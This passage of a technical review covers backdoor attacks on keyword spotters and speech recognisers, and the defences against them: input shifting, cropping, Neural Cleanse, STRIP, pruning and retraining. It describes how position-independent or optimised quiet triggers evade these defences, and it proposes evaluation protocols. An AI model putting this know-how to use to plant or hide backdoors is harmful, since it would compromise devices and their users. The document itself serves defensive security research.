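Multiplying the rate on clips by the number of windows doesn't give the hourly rate either. A hop of 0.1 seconds gives 36,000 windows per hour, and 3.6% of those is about 1,300, but the plain system produced only 0.8 false alarms per hour. The threshold and smoothing remove most isolated errors but let through errors that persist over several windows. The same should apply to a backdoor, so how its successes and failures cluster in time matters as much as their number.

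López-Espejo and colleagues report that performance on clips seems to be highly correlated with performance on streams, which would make clips a reasonable way to compare ordinary keyword spotters. But the correlation is between word-recognition scores, so we can't use it to predict how a model reacts to half a trigger.

Testing on clips cut exactly around the word can also overstate a model's accuracy. In *SYNASPOT*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested a model for Mandarin phrases. Its equal error rate, the error rate when misses and false alarms are equally frequent, was 4.24% with exact boundaries around the phrase, 11.51% with a fixed 1.5-second window and 18.38% with a fixed 2-second window.

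### Counting false activations

Developers of wake-word detectors usually fix an acceptable rate of false alarms and then measure how many wake phrases the detector misses. The detector by Reuter and colleagues missed 1.7% of the "Hey Snips" recordings at one false alarm per hour and 5.4% at 0.1 per hour. At 0.1 per hour, a 318,000-parameter network by Alvarez and Park missed 0.87% of the wake phrases in clean recordings but 9.99% in real voice queries. The original encoder that Kim and colleagues tested missed 4.51% at 0.47 false alarms per hour.

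Measuring such low rates requires long recordings. If false alarms occur at random, a test of T hours with no false alarms rules out only rates above about 3/T per hour, at 95% confidence. Showing that a rate is below 0.1 per hour therefore requires about 30 hours without a false alarm. The 800 test clips in the bird chirp experiment contain 13 minutes of audio, so even zero false alarms on them would not rule out a rate of about 13 per hour. Reuter and colleagues used 121.4 hours of test audio, and some of Alvarez and Park's test sets contain about 1,000 hours of audio without the wake phrase.

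The false alarm rate also depends on the audio. The drone's detector produced about one false alarm per hour with rotor noise alone. Lin and colleagues counted 25 to 50 per hour when the recordings also contained sounds such as footsteps, alarms and traffic. They counted more than 100 per hour with speech nearby, although some of that speech contained real command words. Adding similar sounds to the training data as negative examples roughly halved these rates.

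The most important recordings for testing a backdoored model would contain sounds that resemble the trigger, such as real barking if the trigger is a dog bark. Comparing the backdoored model with a clean one on the same audio would show how many false activations come from the backdoor.

An average over clips can hide such cases. Krčo and colleagues tested the speaker-activated backdoor on people with the same accent as the target speaker, using 20 clips per person. In one test with Whisper-large, all 22 false activations came from two people, so more than half of their clips activated the backdoor. It would not activate in most homes, but it could activate many times a day in a home with one of those two people.

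### Backdoor tests on continuous audio

Nafez and colleagues ran the closest backdoor test to continuous listening, in an attack on speech transcription. One person read 50 sentences aloud in a single session. Software collected more than three seconds of speech at a time, cutting the audio at natural pauses. It then searched each piece for a chosen word, mixed the trigger digitally into that word and passed the piece to the recogniser. The attack succeeded 90.0% of the time on Whisper-medium and 84.1% on MMS, a multilingual recogniser.

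This test shows that the backdoor works when speech arrives in pieces. But it avoids the timing problem, because the software has the word's position and the cuts fall in pauses, so the recogniser gets the whole trigger. Nafez and colleagues also played the trigger from a loudspeaker in an office, using the timing from the digital experiment, with success rates of 89.2% and 82.5%.

None of the backdoor experiments described here includes results for a keyword spotter on a continuous stream with smoothing, a threshold and a lockout. A position-independent trigger would probably produce high posteriors in many live windows, given the high success rates at random offsets, with live voices, and in Zhang and colleagues' work on wake-word recognition. It is not known how often playing the trigger once would activate a complete detector, what effect truncated triggers would have, or how many false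 activations per hour a backdoor adds.

### Sounds that wake or silence ordinary devices

Smart speakers with no known backdoor provide some evidence about how real decision chains behave. Schönherr and colleagues placed 11 of them around a loudspeaker and played television shows, news and speech recordings, while light sensors recorded each time a device woke up. The English-language material was 13 samples of 24 hours each. The counts below exclude cases where someone said the wake word or a related word.

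| Wake word | Accidental activations |
|---|---|
| "Cortana" | 197 |
| "Alexa" | 99 |
| "Computer" | 77 |
| "Amazon" | 57 |
| "Echo" | 43 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 16 |
| "Hey Siri" | 8 |

That is about one accidental activation per three hours of material for "Alexa", and one per 39 hours for "Hey Siri". Most came from similar-sounding speech, such as "a city" for "Hey Siri". About six hours of environmental noise activated none of the devices, but in the television shows a car horn activated "Alexa" and a ringing phone activated "Amazon". An unpoisoned detector can therefore react to non-speech sounds, which is another reason to play a backdoor's trigger to a clean model as a control.

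Schönherr and colleagues played every sample twice because the same recording could give different results between runs, which they attribute partly to the windows falling at slightly different points in the audio. They then took each sound that had woken a device and replayed it ten times. On the Amazon and Google speakers, about three quarters of these sounds worked at least four times. The sounds probably scored close to the threshold, where a small shift can change the decision. A backdoor trigger with a borderline score would presumably be just as erratic, so a single successful demonstration would be weak evidence that it works reliably.

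For some wake words, Amazon's server also accepted about half of the accidental activations. Microsoft's accepted only 8 of the 197 for "Cortana". A phrase that sounds like the wake word can fool both the local model and the server's, unlike a chirp that relies on a backdoor in the local model. Amazon's server also compares recordings from different devices, and if many devices activate on the same sound at once, as during a television broadcast, it signals them to stop.

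An attacker may also want to keep a device from waking up. *Adversarial Music* (2019) describes background music that, when played in the same room, stops an Amazon Alexa device from detecting its wake word. The experimenters built an imitation of the detector from published details and optimised the music against it. Ordinary music at the same volume had no such effect.

Smoothing makes this kind of attack easier. In the earlier illustration, if a wake word produces ten posteriors of 0.95, lowering two of them to 0.02 brings the average down to 0.76, and the device doesn't wake. The music can also play continuously, so nobody has to time it. Smoothing might also help a backdoor that makes the model output "no wake word", because its trigger would have to work in only two windows instead of nine.

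## Shifting, cropping and other defences

The easiest defence against a fixed-offset trigger is to shift the audio before the model classifies it. If a chirp works only when it starts 50 ms into the clip, delaying every clip by 50 ms moves the chirp to 100 ms, where it no longer activates the backdoor. The model's owner doesn't have to know what the trigger sounds like or whether the model has a backdoor. A position-independent trigger still works after the delay, so the owner needs more demanding methods, such as searching the model for the trigger or retraining it.

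### Moving the input

Li and colleagues proposed this defence for pictures. The model classifies T(x) instead of the picture x, where T is a simple transformation such as a flip. The defence needs no clean data and doesn't change the model, so it also suits a model that somebody else runs on a server.

Besides the flip, they tried shrinking each picture by a few pixels, placing it at random in a frame of the original size and filling the rest with zeros. The table gives the attack success rates for the black and grey square in one of their two networks.

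| Change before classification | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Shrink by 2 pixels and pad | 22.7% | 100% |
| Shrink by 4 pixels and pad | 1.6% | 100% |

The four-pixel version of this simple defence lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%. The success rates of two other attacks fell below 4% under the same treatment, but recovered to 98.7% and 90.9% after training with random transformations.

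The attacker's training covered shrinking by up to four pixels, which was also the strongest defence in the comparison, so an owner who shrank the pictures further might have regained some protection. With sound, the owner has no similar option if the attacker trained the trigger at every offset from the start of the clip to the end, because a shift can only move the trigger to another offset used in training.

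Koffas and colleagues note that in audio, such transformations amount to moving the trigger, and that a trigger that works anywhere would escape simple countermeasures of this kind. The bird chirp experiment comes closest to testing the defence on a keyword spotter, but a defensive shift would move the word as well as the chirp. Training with random shifts would help the network tolerate this, but it would also help the chirp work after a shift, so the owner would have to shift the audio further. In the test that moved whole recordings by 80 ms, the trigger was a filter without an offset, and the shift made no difference.

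If the owner crops the first 0.15 seconds from every clip, a 0.1-second chirp at an offset of 0.05 seconds disappears. If the offsets are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9 seconds, the same crop removes the whole chirp in about 6% of clips, removes part of it in another 11%, and leaves it intact in the remaining 83%. A half-second trigger keeps at least 70% of its length wherever it starts. Longer cuts would soon remove parts of the word too.

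Shifting the audio does not protect a keyword spotter that runs on a continuous stream, even against a trigger that works only at a fixed offset. The moving window already presents each sound at many offsets, and a constant delay only moves the start of every window by the same amount. Shifting helps mainly when the attacker controls where the trigger falls in the window, for example by uploading a finished recording to a speech service.

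In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in image classifiers that were triggered by a particular rotation or shift of the whole picture. An owner who always applies the same transformation could accidentally activate such a backdoor. A particular delay would be a poor trigger for a live keyword spotter, because ordinary words pass through every delay as the window moves.

### Damaging the trigger's sound

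If the trigger works at any position, the owner can try changing its sound. In images, changing the trigger's appearance can be enough. When Li and colleagues darkened the grey pixels of their square trigger, the attack's success rate fell sharply, although brightening them had little effect.

Lan and colleagues tested an audio version on keyword spotting by deleting randomly chosen samples from each clip. Deleting a fifth of the samples and joining up the rest shortens a one-second clip to 0.8 seconds and raises all its frequencies by about 25%, which damages the word as well as the trigger. Removing more samples made the fixed whistle, the randomly placed whistle and the optimised trigger less effective. The optimised trigger weakened most slowly, and deleting enough samples to stop it also reduced clean accuracy considerably.

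Milder processing was even less effective against the inaudible trigger of Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024). When they reduced each audio sample from 16 bits to 8, the attack success rate on a model that recognises spoken digits fell only from 98.94% to 98.07%. A median filter, which replaces each sample with the middle value among its neighbours, left the rate at 96.75% or higher.

Yun and colleagues deleted whole frames to defend against FAB, but tested this only on speech recognition. With 20% of the frames deleted, the word error rate without the trigger rose from 11.4% to 17.8%, and the rate with the trigger stayed above 98%. With 40% deleted, the word error rate was 83.2% even without the trigger. Deleting frames throughout a recording leaves most of a siren in place.

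Lan and colleagues suggest using a neural vocoder, a network that generates a speech waveform from acoustic features, as a defence. Because it is trained on real speech, it might leave out a meaningless burst of noise. They did not test this, and they expect it to work less well on natural sounds such as whistles. A vocoder would also be a large addition to a device whose keyword spotter takes up 30 KB.

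### Searching for a single pattern

Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection method, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to all inputs. This normally takes a large change, so if a tiny one is enough to turn every word into "off", the search has probably found a backdoor. An anomaly index measures how far a label stands out from the others, and a value above 2 counts as a detection.

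The search usually applies the same pattern in the same place to all inputs. Koffas and colleagues say that several detection methods depend on a static trigger, and they cite image backdoors by Salem and colleagues that got past Neural Cleanse. But those backdoors varied in pattern as well as location, and the attack needed about 30% of the training data to be poisoned.

A trigger that moves but keeps one waveform is a weaker test of the method, because the search can find a correct answer at any offset. The search could still settle on a mixture of partial copies at several offsets, which would be larger than the real trigger and would lower the anomaly index.

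Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a convolutional keyword spotter with their own position-independent trigger. The anomaly index was 1.40 when the attacker supplied only data and 1.59 when the attacker ran the training, so the method missed both backdoors. But position independence may not be why, because the trigger was quieter than the background noise and there was no fixed-offset version for comparison. They also argue that triggers inserted directly into the audio, including the one by Shi and colleagues, are vulnerable to Neural Cleanse. They report no test of this, but if they are right, position independence alone offers little protection against the method.

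An owner who has the poisoned training clips can also look for the shared waveform by sliding pairs of clips past each other and measuring their correlation. Two one-second clips of random noise would reach a correlation of about 3% at their best alignment by chance. A trigger with a tenth of each clip's energy would raise this to about 9% when the two copies line up, wherever they were in the clips, so random offsets only add some computing time. The default *FlowMur* trigger, with a thousandth of each clip's energy, would contribute only 0.1% and go unnoticed. Real speech is less random than noise and produces higher correlations by chance, so a trigger would have to be louder still to be detected.

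Yun and colleagues judged two defences from image and text models unsuitable for FAB, partly because those defences assume that the attacker wants one particular class. Some backdoors, including FAB, have no target label to search for.

### Pruning and checks on the input

Fine-pruning removes neurons that ordinary audio rarely activates, on the theory that some of them serve only the backdoor. STRIP tests a suspicious clip by mixing other recordings into it and classifying the mixtures. An ordinary "left" should give varied labels, while a strong trigger should keep producing "off". Beatrix compares the network's internal representations of inputs that received the same label, because the network represents triggered clips labelled "off" differently from real recordings of "off".

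Lan and colleagues tried all three on keyword spotting, with both whistles and the optimised trigger:

| Defence | Whistle, fixed offset | Whistle, random offsets | Optimised trigger, random offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Effective | Effective | Ineffective |
| STRIP | Effective | Effective | Ineffective |
| Beatrix | Detected | Detected | Detected on Persian terms, missed on Speech Commands |

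The whistle did not evade any of these defences, even when placed at random. Evading them depended on the optimised waveform, which is much less conspicuous. The whistle attacks were also weaker before any defence was applied, which may have made them easier to remove by pruning.

With the whistles, pruning lowered the attack success rate before it lowered clean accuracy, so the owner could weaken the attack and stop before accuracy fell. With the optimised trigger, clean accuracy fell first, once pruning exceeded 50%. The network apparently used many of the same neurons for the trigger and for ordinary words.

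Lan and colleagues attribute STRIP's failure partly to the random offsets, because a trigger that overlaps speech is harder to recognise. But STRIP detected the randomly placed whistle, which also overlapped speech. Their other explanation, that the added recordings disturb the optimised trigger because it is so subtle, fits the results better. Zhang and colleagues also report that STRIP failed against their very quiet trigger.

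On a device that classifies ten windows a second, STRIP with ten mixtures per window would raise the number of classifications from 10 to 110 per second. Running the check only after a detection would avoid most of the extra classifications. Beatrix requires access to the model's internal values and some clean recordings, which a manufacturer has but a customer may not.

According to Lan and colleagues, Shi and colleagues tested their attack only against fine-pruning. Zhang and colleagues found no pruning level that stopped their attack without a noticeable loss of accuracy, but their example is a speaker-recognition model. They also describe removing the most active neurons first, the reverse of the usual order, so their result may not be comparable with the others.

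For FAB, Yun and colleagues measured pruning on speech recognition:

| Neurons removed | Word error rate without the trigger | Word error rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

Removing 60% of the neurons weakened the backdoor considerably but doubled the error rate on ordinary speech. A keyword spotter built on the same model may give different results, because it uses all of the model's layers.

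### Retraining

Longer fine-tuning worked best against FAB. Yun and colleagues' standard set-up trained the speech recogniser for 25,000 updates on 10 hours of transcribed speech, and the backdoor survived. They then trained all the weights for 80,000 updates, with four batches of recordings per update, which took about 12.8 times as long. With at least 80 hours of transcribed speech, this brought the word error rate with the trigger below 20%. An attacker who planted the backdoor with about twice as much audio regained some of the effect when the developer used up to 60 hours of transcribed speech, but the advantage shrank when the developer used more speech.

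Eighty hours is a lot of data for keyword spotting, given that the second version of Speech Commands contains only about 29 hours. A keyword task might need less, since its labels are simpler, but Yun and colleagues tested the defence only on speech recognition. The usual keyword recipe leaves the foundation model unchanged, so a developer who follows it gets none of this protection. It would be easier to download the original model from its publisher and verify the file.

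Training a small keyword spotter from scratch takes little compute, so an owner who has trustworthy recordings can replace a suspicious model more simply than repair it. If the doubt is only about the recordings, Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping the clips by their acoustic features and removing those that don't fit their label. This could expose a recording of "left" labelled "off", but not the clips in *FlowMur*, whose labels are correct.

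They also propose a majority vote among models trained on different datasets, since an attacker would find it hard to poison most of the datasets. Three 30 KB models still fit on many devices, and two of them could stay idle until the first detects a word. Koffas and colleagues point to training methods that stop a network from learning features found in only a few clips. Neither paper tests these ideas.

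### Comparing neighbouring windows

A live device can check whether its predictions agree across successive windows. With a 100 ms hop, the fixed-offset chirp would work in two windows at most, so requiring agreement across three consecutive windows would stop it. Smoothing already provides much of this protection.

An agreement test across windows does not protect against a position-independent trigger. A 0.1-second trigger fits completely into about nine windows, compared with six for a 0.4-second word, so it would pass the test more easily than a real command.

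A test that looks for short sounds might do better. After a detection, the software could classify the window nine more times, each time silencing a different 0.2-second stretch, starting at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.8 seconds. At least one of these versions removes a 0.1-second trigger completely, wherever it falls. If the answer then changes from "off" to a confident "left", a short sound probably caused the first answer. Silencing part of a real "off" should more often make the classifier uncertain than make it choose another command.

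Half-second triggers would keep at least 60% of their length, so this test could miss them. When a short trigger overlaps the word, silencing the trigger also removes part of the word. None of the experiments described here includes such a check, so the number of real commands it would reject is unknown.

### How to test a defence

Researchers can measure a defence by planting a backdoor themselves and comparing its success rates with and without the defence. A single average over random offsets isn't enough, because the drone described earlier needs about four high posteriors in a row to activate. Suppose a defence halves the success rate of a 0.1-second trigger to 50%. If the trigger now works at every offset in one half of the clip and nowhere in the other, four or five consecutive windows will still respond each time it plays, which is enough to activate the drone. If each of the nine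 windows instead has an independent 50% chance, a run of four occurs in only about 22% of plays.

The test should therefore give a separate rate for each offset, in steps of about 10 ms, and separate the effect of the offset from that of overlap with speech. With Speech Commands, the tester can place each word in a longer stretch of background noise and cut the window at different points. If a 0.4-second word starts at 0 to 0.6 seconds in steps of 0.1, and a 0.1-second trigger is placed at 91 offsets, there are 637 combinations. With 100 clips for each, a small network would classify 63,700 windows, and a success rate near 95% for one combination would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

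Evaluations should also report results for truncated triggers separately. A defence that crops or silences part of the audio truncates more triggers, so it could fail if the model also responds to part of a trigger.

The attacker in the test should know about the defence, because the image defence stopped working once an attacker prepared for it. To test a pruning or input check, the tester should train a new backdoor designed to survive it and repeat the measurements.

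The last stage tests the defence on continuous audio, with smoothing, threshold and lockout all active. The tester plays the trigger at random moments, with and without speech, and counts how often the device activates. If it never activates in 300 plays, the true activation rate is probably below 1%. The tester also plays long recordings that contain sounds similar to the trigger, but not the trigger itself, to measure how many real commands the defence blocks and how many false activations remain, compared with an unpoisoned model.

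Someone who downloads a finished model can't run most of these tests, because only the attacker has the trigger. The downloader can still play barks, whistles, clicks and sirens at many offsets and check whether one label comes up unusually often. This might reveal a backdoor that uses an everyday sound, but it would almost certainly miss one that uses an optimised noise.
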